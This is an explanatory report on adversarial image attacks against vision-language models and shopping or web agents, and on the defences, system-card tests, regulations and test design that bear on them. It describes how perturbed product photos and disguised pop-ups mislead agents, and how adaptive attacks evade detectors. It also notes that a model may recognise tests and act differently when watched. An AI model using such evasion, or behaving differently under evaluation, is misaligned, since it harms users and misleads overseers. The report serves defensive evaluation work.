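| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary CLIP | 121.6 → 4.1 | 76.7 → 1.5 | 45.3 → 0.0 |
| | FARE | 107.8 → 45.2 | 67.6 → 33.0 | 26.4 → 9.4 |
| | DAFT | 105.3 → 48.1 | 66.7 → 34.5 | 25.2 → 8.7 |
| Malik and colleagues | Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 → 12.9 | 75.5 → 28.4 | 42.9 → 6.2 |
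| | FARE | 108.7 → 67.2 | 67.1 → 40.9 | 31.0 → 15.5 |
| | AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 → 102.3 | 72.4 → 57.8 | 39.0 → 29.5 |

FARE's caption score under attack is 31.0 in one paper, 45.2 in another and 67.2 in the third, at the same budget and on the same VLM. The AdPO paper used a FARE encoder trained against a budget of only 2/255, compared with 4/255 in the other two. Malik and colleagues ran a single attack per image, while the other teams ran several in turn. AdPO and AdvXLCLIP-L therefore can't be ranked reliably from this table. Comparisons within one paper are safer. AdPO clearly beats FARE in its own paper, but DAFT leads FARE by only a point or two on VQAv2, which could be chance with 1,000 examples.

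These defences reduce ordinary accuracy most on reading tasks. With DAFT, correct answers about text in clean pictures fell by almost half, from 45.3% to 25.2%. A shopping agent that works from screenshots has to read prices, so this encoder could cause wrong purchases even without an attacker. DAFT also lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognising car models from 78.6% to 57.3%. AdPO and AdvXLCLIP-L lowered accuracy on TextVQA by much less, 1.6 and 3.9 points respectively.

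AdPO protects less at the budgets typically used to attack agents. VQAv2 accuracy with AdPO was 22.5% at 8/255, the budget used in Qian and Kang's shop, and 14.9% at 16/255.

The defences look better in targeted tests. At 4/255, attacks with 10,000 steps made LLaVA output a chosen sentence in all 100 trials with ordinary CLIP, in three with FARE and in none with AdPO. But the chosen sentences, such as "An earthquake is about to happen", were mostly unrelated to the pictures. Liu and colleagues found that AdPO is much weaker when the false description is close to the true one. In one failure, the model described a woman's white frisbee as a white plate. A merchant who wants an expensive coffee machine to pass for a cheap one needs this kind of small error, so zero successes in 100 trials is weak evidence that AdPO would stop the merchant's attack.

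### A stronger attack on the same encoders

Malik and colleagues ran two attacks at 8/255. The first used 100 steps of Auto-PGD and one reference caption per image. The second used several reference captions in turn, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The table gives average caption scores.

| Encoder | Clean | First attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
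| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the VLM | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 |

Auto-PGD with 100 steps is a reasonably strong attack, and many papers would have tested nothing stronger. Under a stronger attack, FARE lost two thirds of the score it had kept against Auto-PGD, while AdvXLCLIP-L lost about a third. AdPO did better than FARE but was similarly limited under the stronger attack.

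Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to the constraint that keeps encoders such as FARE close to CLIP's original embeddings. The evidence is mixed, because AdvXLCLIP-L was also trained on far more data. Another of their encoders, trained without the constraint but only on ImageNet, scored 7.3 under the stronger attack, below FARE. Large-scale training on captioned images therefore probably matters more than dropping the constraint.

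The last row of the table adds adversarial training of the projector and language model, with the encoder fixed. The gain is small for captions but larger for questions, where average accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was still about zero. If the encoder's output is already wrong, the language model has little information with which to correct it, so a developer who wants a robust VLM has to start with the encoder.

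### Cleaning the picture first

Diffusion purification stopped nearly all the M-Attack-V2 images, but only at a setting strong enough to risk changing details such as a price. Tests can also overrate it, because its random noise and long chain of computation can both mask the gradients that attacks rely on. A test that doesn't correct for this measures only how well purification works against attackers who don't know about it.

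Malik and colleagues tried the simpler defence of adding noise without restoring the picture. It barely affected answers about clean images, and it raised an ordinary CLIP model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of a robust encoder. Their explanation is that the attack pushes a picture's embedding into an unusual region where small changes have large effects, and noise moves it partly back. Adding noise raised the similarity between clean and attacked embeddings from 0.53 to 0.71. For their robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little to correct.

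The benefit of noise held up against an attacker who averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image. But Malik and colleagues concede that it does not extend to adaptive attackers with full white-box knowledge, and they recommend noise only as a practical measure against less informed ones. Noise may also work less well against Qian and Kang's product photos, though nobody has tested this. They pushed the photos' embeddings toward those of cheap everyday goods, so noise might have no unusual position to correct.

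Warning the model in the prompt worked less well. An earlier study had found that telling a VLM the image might be adversarial made it more robust, but when Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger attack, the gain for ordinary models was marginal.

### Checking the price before the purchase

Qian and Kang also tested a system they call verify-then-act. They say specialised software outside the neural network checks the user's critical constraints before the agent may act. They ran it and two robust encoders on Mobile-Agent-v2 in the same 200 scenarios.

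| Defence | Expensive item chosen under attack | Accuracy on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| FARE (Robust CLIP) | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-act with FARE | 9% | 87% |

The paper does not mention recomputing the photos for each defence. If Qian and Kang reused the photos they had made for the undefended agent, the robust encoders faced a transfer attack, and part of their apparent benefit may come simply from being different encoders. Another result supports this suspicion. The same attack succeeded 39% to 52% of the time against encoders other than CLIP that had no special training against attacks, compared with 53% and 58% against the robust encoders. An attacker with the robust encoders' weights would probably succeed more often.

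The price check is sounder because it can use information that the merchant's photo does not affect. If the software takes the price from the shop's checkout data, a photo that makes the item look cheap does not change that price. A text reader that scans the whole screenshot offers weaker protection because it also processes the photo, and Qian and Kang warn that attackers could target the text reader itself. The check has to be independent of the photo, because a second model that receives the same altered photo may make the same mistake, as Wu and colleagues found with evaluators.

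Adding FARE to the check lowered the attack's success rate from 12% to 9%, a difference of six scenarios. If FARE reduced the success rate by the same proportion with and without the check, the expected rate would be 12% × 58/82, or 8.5%. The two measures therefore seem to work about as well together as separately, at least against an attacker who prepared for neither.

The check prevents 70 wrong purchases in 100 attacked tasks, but it also lowers accuracy on clean pages by 8 points, spoiling 8 in 100 clean tasks. If both mistakes are equally bad for the user, the check does more good than harm only when more than about one task in ten contains an altered photo. If a spoiled task is only a tenth as bad as a wrong purchase, perhaps because the agent just asks the user to confirm, the threshold drops to about one in 90. Qian and Kang do not report whether the spoiled tasks ended in a refusal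 or a wrong purchase, so the right threshold for their system is unknown.

### Attacks made for the defence

A fixed attack takes no account of the defence, while an adaptive one is built to get around it. Against a robust encoder, the adaptive attacker recomputes the image with that encoder's gradients. Against a detector that gives each image an alarm score D, the attacker can minimise

L(x′) + λ · D(x′)

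where L is the loss on the attacker's target and λ sets how much weight to give to staying undetected. The resulting image fools the model and keeps the alarm quiet at the same time.

After Athalye and colleagues published their results in 2018, many defenders began to try adaptive attacks on their own systems. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and three colleagues examined 13 defences whose creators had already attempted adaptive tests, and got past all 13. No standard set of attacks is therefore enough. A tester has to work out which part of a defence makes attacks fail and design an attack for that part.

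*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, extended this to language models. It used gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers to get past 12 defences against jailbreaks and injected text. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

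*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for web agents by placing pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up showed a harmless-looking notice, such as "Your session has expired", and its button led to the attacker's page or started a download. An attack succeeded if the agent entered text on a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested the file before the defence stopped it. The fixed attacker used the same pop-ups against every defence. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked but not its weights, and used a language model to revise the wording and background for up to ten rounds, with feedback after each.

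| Defence | Kind of agent | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-context examples | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Average of 11 defences | Screenshot and page elements | 81% | 92% |
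| Average of 10 defences | Screenshot only | 78% | 92% |

The averages rise only moderately because most of the defences did almost nothing even against the fixed pop-ups, which succeeded 89% to 92% of the time with no defence. Several of the defences had cut success to nearly zero on older pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly. Much of that apparent strength disappeared when the pop-ups became less obvious, before anyone adapted an attack to the defences.

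SnapGuard did well for the wrong reason. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the picture's complexity, and plain borders in the screenshots pushed most attack pages below the threshold. The adaptive attacker could choose a different background, which probably removed this clue. A rise of a few points means less for the defences that started near 90%. Zhang and colleagues give no adaptive result for an undefended agent, so the revised pop-ups may just have been more persuasive.

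They also retrained one detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell to 0% on both kinds of agent, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one and 76.7% on the other. The original detector's figures in this comparison come from the fixed attack, so the retrained detector was apparently never tested against an adaptive one. The 0% may therefore overrate the defence, as may the earlier results that the benchmark was built to check.

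Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel perturbations, so none of these rates predict the effect of an altered photo, though their method applies better to that case. If a detector can learn to react to borders, another can learn to react to the texture of one attack's perturbation and miss the next attack. The benchmark's attacker had only ten tries and no gradients, whereas an attacker with the weights of an image detector can follow its gradient. Attackers may not even need gradients to evade existing detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, WAInjectBench, found that detectors of injected content largely fail on imperceptible perturbations.

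Guards that examine the agent's proposed action should carry over more easily, because whether a purchase is wrong doesn't depend on how the attacker caused it. But DeAction receives the same screenshot as the agent, so an altered photo might mislead both. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with one kind of agent, and in 5 of 60 with the other.

### What a breakable defence is worth

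Defenders can reply that locks and spam filters can be defeated too, and that a defence is useful if it makes attacks harder or less harmful. This is a good argument for only some defences.

Computing costs are unlikely to deter a merchant. Qian and Kang needed about 45 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor to alter a photo. If an hour on the processor costs $2, altering a photo costs 2.5 cents. A defence that made this take a hundred times longer would raise the cost to $2.50, which the merchant would recover by selling one $400 coffee machine. The same photo also works on every agent that visits the page and runs the same model.

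Restricting what the attacker knows does more to hinder an attack. A merchant who can't obtain the encoder's weights has to use a transfer attack, which is less reliable and may require testing many images on the live system. Robust training can also help if it forces the attacker to make larger pixel changes, which people notice more often. Neither benefit is permanent, since weights can leak and transfer attacks have improved quickly.

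Limits on damage are more reliable. Suppose 1,000 agents shopping for a $50 machine see the altered photo of the $400 one. If the attack succeeds 82% of the time, their users overpay by $287,000 in total. A price check that lowers the success rate to 12% cuts the loss to $42,000, and even if an adaptive attacker doubled that rate to 24%, the loss would be $84,000. A $60 spending limit enforced by the payment software would block the purchase however badly the model misread the photo.

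A breakable defence does harm when it leads a developer to give an agent more freedom. If a fixed attack succeeds 16% of the time, a developer might let the agent spend money without confirmation, and would regret it if the true rate were 81%. The spending limit avoids this risk because its protection doesn't depend on how good the tester's attack was.

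## What developers report before release, and what standards and laws ask

People outside a company usually learn how its closed model handles attacks from the system card, where the developer describes its tests and the risks it found. The 2026 cards give detailed results for instructions planted in web pages and documents, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has no result for images altered with gradients. The main standards and laws on AI security don't require such a result or define a passing score.

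### What OpenAI tested on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers several kinds of attack. Two of its tests use GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to write attacks automatically.

| Test | What the attacker does | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | Makes disallowed requests that combine text and pictures | Generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Uses prompts written by attacker models such as GPT-Red | High refusal rates |
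| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Adjusts the attack to the model's answers | Better than earlier models |
| Prompt injection, internal | Plants instructions found by GPT-Red | 99.79% of attacks resisted |
| Prompt injection, external | Plants instructions from a set of 1,810 attacks | 8.5% success within 15 attempts |
| Images altered with gradients | | Not reported |

"Not reported" means that the card's sections on vision and robustness describe no such test. OpenAI may have run one and left it out, and an outsider couldn't rule that out without the company's records.

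The image input test is a poor substitute for testing a model on photos altered by a merchant, because the test assumes that the user is the attacker. The model passes by responding safely, usually by refusing. A merchant's altered photo contains no request to refuse, and the model should read it correctly and keep shopping. A model could therefore score perfectly on the image input test and still buy the wrong coffee machine because of an altered photo.

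The external injection test, run by the security company Gray Swan, is closer to the merchant's attack. In it, third parties try to make the agent steal data, destroy files or make unauthorised payments while it writes code, calls tools or operates a computer. But these attacks all rely on readable instructions, which an altered photo doesn't contain.

The two injection tests show how much a score can depend on who supplies the attacks. On GPT-Red's attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold. On Gray Swan's, it fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%, about threefold. The GPT-Red figures count single attacks and the Gray Swan figures count any success within 15 attempts, but this explains little of the difference. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold fall. A more likely explanation is that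 OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model, which therefore learned most about the kind of attack GPT-Red writes. An image test could mislead in the same way if a developer trained an encoder against PGD and then reported only its resistance to PGD.

Relying on human attackers can also make a model look safer than it is. In an earlier experiment on GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from the Gray Swan competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI testing institutes. This shared authorship makes developers more likely to report results on a common benchmark, but it also means that the companies being scored helped to build it.

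The card also shows how often the agent makes unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% when it had a policy on when to ask the user for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. Such a policy could also stop some purchases caused by an altered photo, provided the user sees the real price before approving. If the agent writes the approval request itself, the request may repeat its misreading of the photo.

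### Claude's results by setting and number of attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, divides its prompt-injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use. It reports that the model is Anthropic's most robust so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The table of contents has no section on adversarial images, although the computer-use or browser tests could include such images.

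Anthropic's cards for earlier models show why developers have to report the setting and the number of attempts with any success rate. The technology news sites VentureBeat and The Decoder reported the Claude figures below.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based agent, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
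| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based agent, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based agent, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 could be described as immune or badly exposed, depending on which row of results a developer published. The row for the screen-based agent matters most for image attacks.

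The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. It took 200, so attacks must succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. Similarly, a merchant whose photo fails on one agent may gain little from trying again on the same page, and much more from trying another page or product.

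The last four rows can't be used to rank the two companies, because OpenAI's figure comes from attacks collected in early 2026 and Anthropic's may come from a different selection. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%. If all the attacks were text, the result doesn't measure resistance to optimised pixels.

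Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises better vision, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use. Altered screenshots exploit both abilities, so a result for the previous version may no longer apply. For example, M-Attack succeeded far more often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

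Robustness to text attacks can get worse too. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card for that release says that jailbreak resistance regressed and that the company adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may be less likely to follow planted instructions than it would be in ordinary use, which would make the published injection rates too low.

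### What outside evaluators can do

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card for Fable 5.1 internally. Outside evaluators also tested versions of the model, some with harmlessness training and some without, and Anthropic used their findings when deciding to launch.

Such access can change a product before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes 18 days of tests on biological risks, from October 26 to November 13. OpenAI provided several variants, including one with its biological safeguards removed. An early variant, tested without the separate classifiers that screen conversations, rarely refused to help evade checks on DNA orders or similar screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had comparable access to the previous model. AISI's *GPT-6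 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests done before release with the model's cybersecurity classifiers turned off.

Turning safeguards off lets an evaluator observe the model more directly but doesn't provide gradients. Without gradients, the evaluator has to rely on transfer attacks, and a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of what someone with the weights could do.

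In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Access like an employee's does not necessarily include gradients, because a company can let its staff query an unreleased model without letting them run their own code on its weights. Evaluators who report on image attacks should state whether they had access to gradients or could only query the model.

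A developer could also allow a gradient test without sharing the weights. The evaluator would write the attack, and the developer would run it on its own machines and return the altered images with a log of the losses. If an image works, the evaluator can confirm this by sending it to the released model. If none works, the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the code on the right version with the right settings. The log would help, since a loss that never changed would suggest a broken attack.

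Computing time would probably not prevent this. At the speed of Zini and colleagues' encoder attack, attacking 1,000 photos would take about 28 hours on one processor. Leading closed models may have larger encoders, but their developers have many more processors. For comparison, SecureBio's assessment lasted two and a half weeks.

### What the standards and laws require

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (2025), is voluntary and is meant to help with "establishing a common language". It describes gradient attacks in detail and lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the more resilient defences against them. A tester can use it to check that a plan covers every major type of attack, but it doesn't specify which attacks to run or how many successful attacks are acceptable.

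The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and two of its articles bear on adversarial images. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

But Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications or controls safety components. An agent that ranks scanned CVs would normally be covered, but one that buys coffee machines normally would not. Under the original text, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2, 2027 to AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August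 2028, so the actual dates depend on that amendment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", regardless of their use. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

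The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model above this threshold. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Many of the open VLMs in the white-box experiments are about this size. Developers can therefore release models that are easy to attack, and that others build into agents, without any duty under Article 55.

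Larger models must be tested to find and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code commit to making their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning as examples. Anthropic uses its compliance framework to show how it meets the code. A developer could follow the code carefully and never test whether an altered product photo makes an agent overspend, because fraud against individual shoppers is not obviously a systemic risk.

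Technical specification TS 104 223 (2025) from the European standards body ETSI, which also became a European standard, requires that the models developers release have been "tested as part of a security assessment process". Its examples of AI-specific attacks are tampering with training data and two ways of extracting information about that data, so a team that tested only for these attacks would miss altered images.

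ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard from 2023, comes closest to the mathematics of perturbation budgets. It describes how to use formal methods to prove that a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes within a defined range. The user has to choose the range, and such proofs are hardest to obtain for the large models that drive agents.

| Text | Binding? | Perturbation budget | Attacks to run | Pass mark |
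|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | None | Classifies attacks, requires none | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems | None | Names adversarial examples, but no method | "Appropriate level" |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | None | Adversarial testing, unspecified | None |
| EU code of practice | For signatories | None | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning as examples | Developer sets its own criteria |
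| ETSI TS 104 223 | No, unless a law or contract adopts it | None | Security testing, unspecified | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No, unless a law or contract adopts it | User chooses | Formal methods instead of attacks | None |

None of the six sets a budget or a numerical pass mark. This could change for Article 15, because European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the Act. A system that follows a standard the Commission has accepted counts as meeting the corresponding requirement. If such a standard included a budget and a maximum attack success rate, many developers would treat them as the legal limit.

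### Should a rule set the number?

Developers who choose their own limits can pick ones their models already meet, change them after getting the results, or publish only the setting with the best score. A common threshold would prevent this, help buyers compare products, and protect careful developers from losing customers to rivals that skipped the test. Legislators have shown they're willing to set technical numbers, since the AI Act fixes the amount of computation above which a model needs adversarial testing.

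A rule that set only a maximum attack success rate would settle very little. If the limit were 10%, Opus 4.6 would pass in coding but fail as a screen-based agent after a single attack attempt. GPT-6 Astra would pass Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts but fail against M-Attack-V2. The rule would also have to specify the attack, the budget, the number of attempts, the agent's setting and the definition of success.

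A rule that specifies the attack and the success limit becomes outdated quickly. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues' attack was a sensible choice for a standard. All six closed models later tested with the newer M-Attack-V2 would have met a 10% limit on the older attack's success rate, so a standard that took three years to write and approve could have certified them all. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on most images against every one of them.

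A fixed test also rewards developers for training against it. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's results on GPT-Red's attacks and on Gray Swan's suggests how large this effect could be. With image attacks, there is also a risk that a developer meets a limit on PGD's success through gradient masking.

The most serious objection to setting a maximum error rate is that the rate may not reflect how much harm the errors do. An agent that misreads one photo in five but can't spend more than $60 may be safer than one that misreads one in 50 and has full use of a credit card. In the AgentHijack test, UI-TARS would have failed under a rule based on text output but passed under one based on completed attacks, perhaps only because it wasn't capable enough to complete them.

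Some developers act on bad results even when no law sets a limit, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's report. But the right answer in that test was obvious, since the model should have refused every request. With altered photos, developers can reasonably disagree about how many errors are tolerable, and people outside a company can't object to its limit without seeing it.

These objections apply much more to a permanent numerical limit for all models than to fixed reporting rules. A regulator could require every developer of a multimodal agent to publish a gradient test, including its budget, number of attempts and success rule, and to set the pass mark before running it. The AI Act already has a similar rule for accuracy, which requires developers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Regulators could then add numerical limits for uses where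 a single error does serious damage, such as large payments, and review them as attacks improve. A developer could still choose a lenient pass mark for other uses, but its customers would know what it was.

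## Setting the test: threats, attacks, budgets and sample sizes

A developer who agrees to publish a gradient test still has to decide which attacker to imitate, how hard to search and how many failures to accept. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise testers to start by specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Otherwise, no result can refute the claim that an agent is robust, because the developer can always reply that the attacker had an unfair advantage.

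### The threat table

| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The photo in their own listing | The shop's layout and some open encoders | The agent to buy their product |
| Advertiser | An advert or pop-up and the page behind it | How the agent's defences work | A sign-in, a permission or a download |
| Site owner | A large region of a page | The weights, if the agent's model is open | A command run on the user's computer |
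| Sender of a document | Every pixel of a scan or attachment | The likely request, such as "summarise this" | Private data, or a wrong figure in the summary |
| Person near a robot | A printed object in the camera's view | The type of robot and perhaps its model | A wrong movement or a missed hazard |

The seller is the merchant in the shop Qian and Kang built, and the site owner is the attacker in AgentHijack. The advertiser comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of web-agent defences. A developer would have to add an image attack to those tests.

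Developers can leave out of the test any attackers who can't reach their agent. For example, an agent that only processes emailed invoices never visits a shop, so its developer can leave out sellers. The developer still has to consider suppliers, since any of them could send an altered document.

The knowledge column is the easiest to fill in too optimistically. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The developer may keep a value secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. For example, a secret crop qualifies if it is chosen at random for each screenshot, but not if it is fixed, because an attacker who submits enough pictures could find out where it falls.

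### Matching attacks and budgets to the threat

| Attacker | Attack | Objective | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | PGD on the photo alone, and a transfer attack | A click on the seller's listing | 4, 8 and 16/255 |
| Advertiser | A patch in the advert's slot, and reworded visible text | A click on the advert | 16/255 and no limit |
| Site owner | A patch trained on many screenshots | A command that the parser accepts | 32/255 and no limit |
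| Sender of a document | PGD on the whole image | A chosen sentence or tool call | 4, 8 and 16/255 |
| Person near a robot | A printed patch, averaged over many views | A chosen movement, or any unsafe one | No pixel limit, but a fixed size |

The budgets depend on who might notice the change. A seller's photo has to attract human customers, so large changes would cost the seller money. An advert can look like almost anything, and nobody has an original to compare it with. The 32/255 budget for site owners follows AgentHijack, in which Liu and colleagues used a 700 by 500 pixel patch that could differ from its starting picture by about 32 steps per pixel value.

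A developer should publish the results for every budget, since attack success can rise steeply just above any single one. Even from the full set, readers learn little about how the model would handle attackers who ignore pixel limits. Carlini and colleagues note that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, and even a model that resists small changes may fail under them.

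The attack's objective should match the attacker's goal as closely as possible. Qian and Kang tested a general-purpose momentum attack and their own attack, designed for shopping, on the same 200 scenarios. The general attack succeeded in 65% of scenarios with white-box access to Mobile-Agent-v2 and 18% on GPT-4o, compared with 82% and 41% for the shopping attack. A tester who used only the general attack would have underestimated transfer to GPT-4o by more than half.

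Running several attacks helps only if they work differently. Carlini and colleagues consider it more useful to run either BIM or PGD alongside a different method than to run both BIM and PGD, which gave nearly the same results in Paredes La Torre's shop experiment.

The tester should also count a photo as broken if any of the attacks works on it, as AutoAttack does. Suppose PGD works on 30 of 100 photos and a transfer attack works on 25 of the others. An attacker who can try both will succeed on 55 photos, although the two attacks average only 27.5.

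The test images should come from the agent's intended use. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, M-Attack-V2 succeeded against Claude 3.7 on 67% of ordinary photos, 73% of aerial images and 83% of chest X-rays. A developer of a medical agent who relied on the result for ordinary photos would have underestimated the risk.

### Which models to attack

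The main target is the release candidate, with the same weights, image sizes, tiling and parser that users will get. Small differences in image processing can determine the result. Wu and colleagues report that their transfer attack on web agents depended on optimising the photo at only 180 pixels, presumably because the photo appears small in the agent's screenshot.

The tester should also attack every open component that receives the image, including captioners, text readers and any model that checks the agent's work. One defence by Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each image separately and replace the open captioner's caption if the two disagreed. This cut the success rate of attacks on the captioner to nearly zero. But 38% of GPT-4o's own captions served the attacker in the transfer tests, so the defence may be much weaker against an attacker who targets it.

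The developer needs to repeat the test after every update that changes the encoder, projector, image processing or parser. Replaying saved attack images on the new version takes little compute, but it only measures how well attacks made for the old version transfer, so the developer also has to recompute the images against the new one. An unchanged model needs retesting too, perhaps every few months, because attacks improve.

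### Should white-box results decide a release?

A white-box test gives the attacker the model's weights, which sellers don't have when the model is closed. On the published evidence, many ordinary VLMs would fail such a test at 8/255. A developer who had to pass it might add defences that make the model worse at harmless tasks, just to stop an attack that sellers can't carry out. Carlini and colleagues accept a version of this objection, writing that even a small loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes do little harm.

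White-box testing is useful because it covers attackers the developer can't predict. Someone with the weights can run any transfer attack and also follow the model's own gradients, so a sound white-box result limits how well anyone with the same control over the image can do. Resisting a transfer attack establishes no such limit, because the next attacker may choose better surrogates. Transfer attacks also now take little compute. M-Attack-V2 did better with 100 steps than M-Attack did with 500, and a version that used two crops per step took about 24 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

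The reliability of the white-box ceiling depends on how thorough the attack search is. If a transferred photo works where the white-box attack failed, the tester has to count it in the white-box result and find out why the white-box attack failed.

A white-box gate is most justified when mistakes are hard to undo, as with payments, deleted files and sent messages. The gate should apply to what the whole agent does, so that a developer can pass it by adding a spending limit even if the VLM misreads many photos. For a closed model that only writes captions, it is more reasonable to base the release decision on transfer attacks, because attackers don't have the weights. This reason no longer applies if the developer publishes them.

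### Checking that the attack works

Carlini and colleagues list checks based on mistakes in earlier studies, but warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't pass them all.

The easiest check is to keep doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. The tester should also vary the step size. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack succeeded on 46% of images with steps of 0.25 on the 0-to-255 scale and on 86% to 87% with steps of 1 or larger, so testing only the small steps would have missed about half of the successful attacks. Likewise, the tester should add random restarts until the attack stops succeeding on more images.

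Removing the limit on pixel changes should raise the success rate to about 100%, but on an agent this depends on which pixels the attacker may change. If the attacker controls only a product photo, the agent can still read the price beside it, so even a correctly implemented unlimited attack may fail. The tester should therefore also let the attacker change the whole screenshot. The attacker could then swap the prices, so a success rate well below 100% would suggest that the attack is broken or that the agent often fails at shopping even without an attack.

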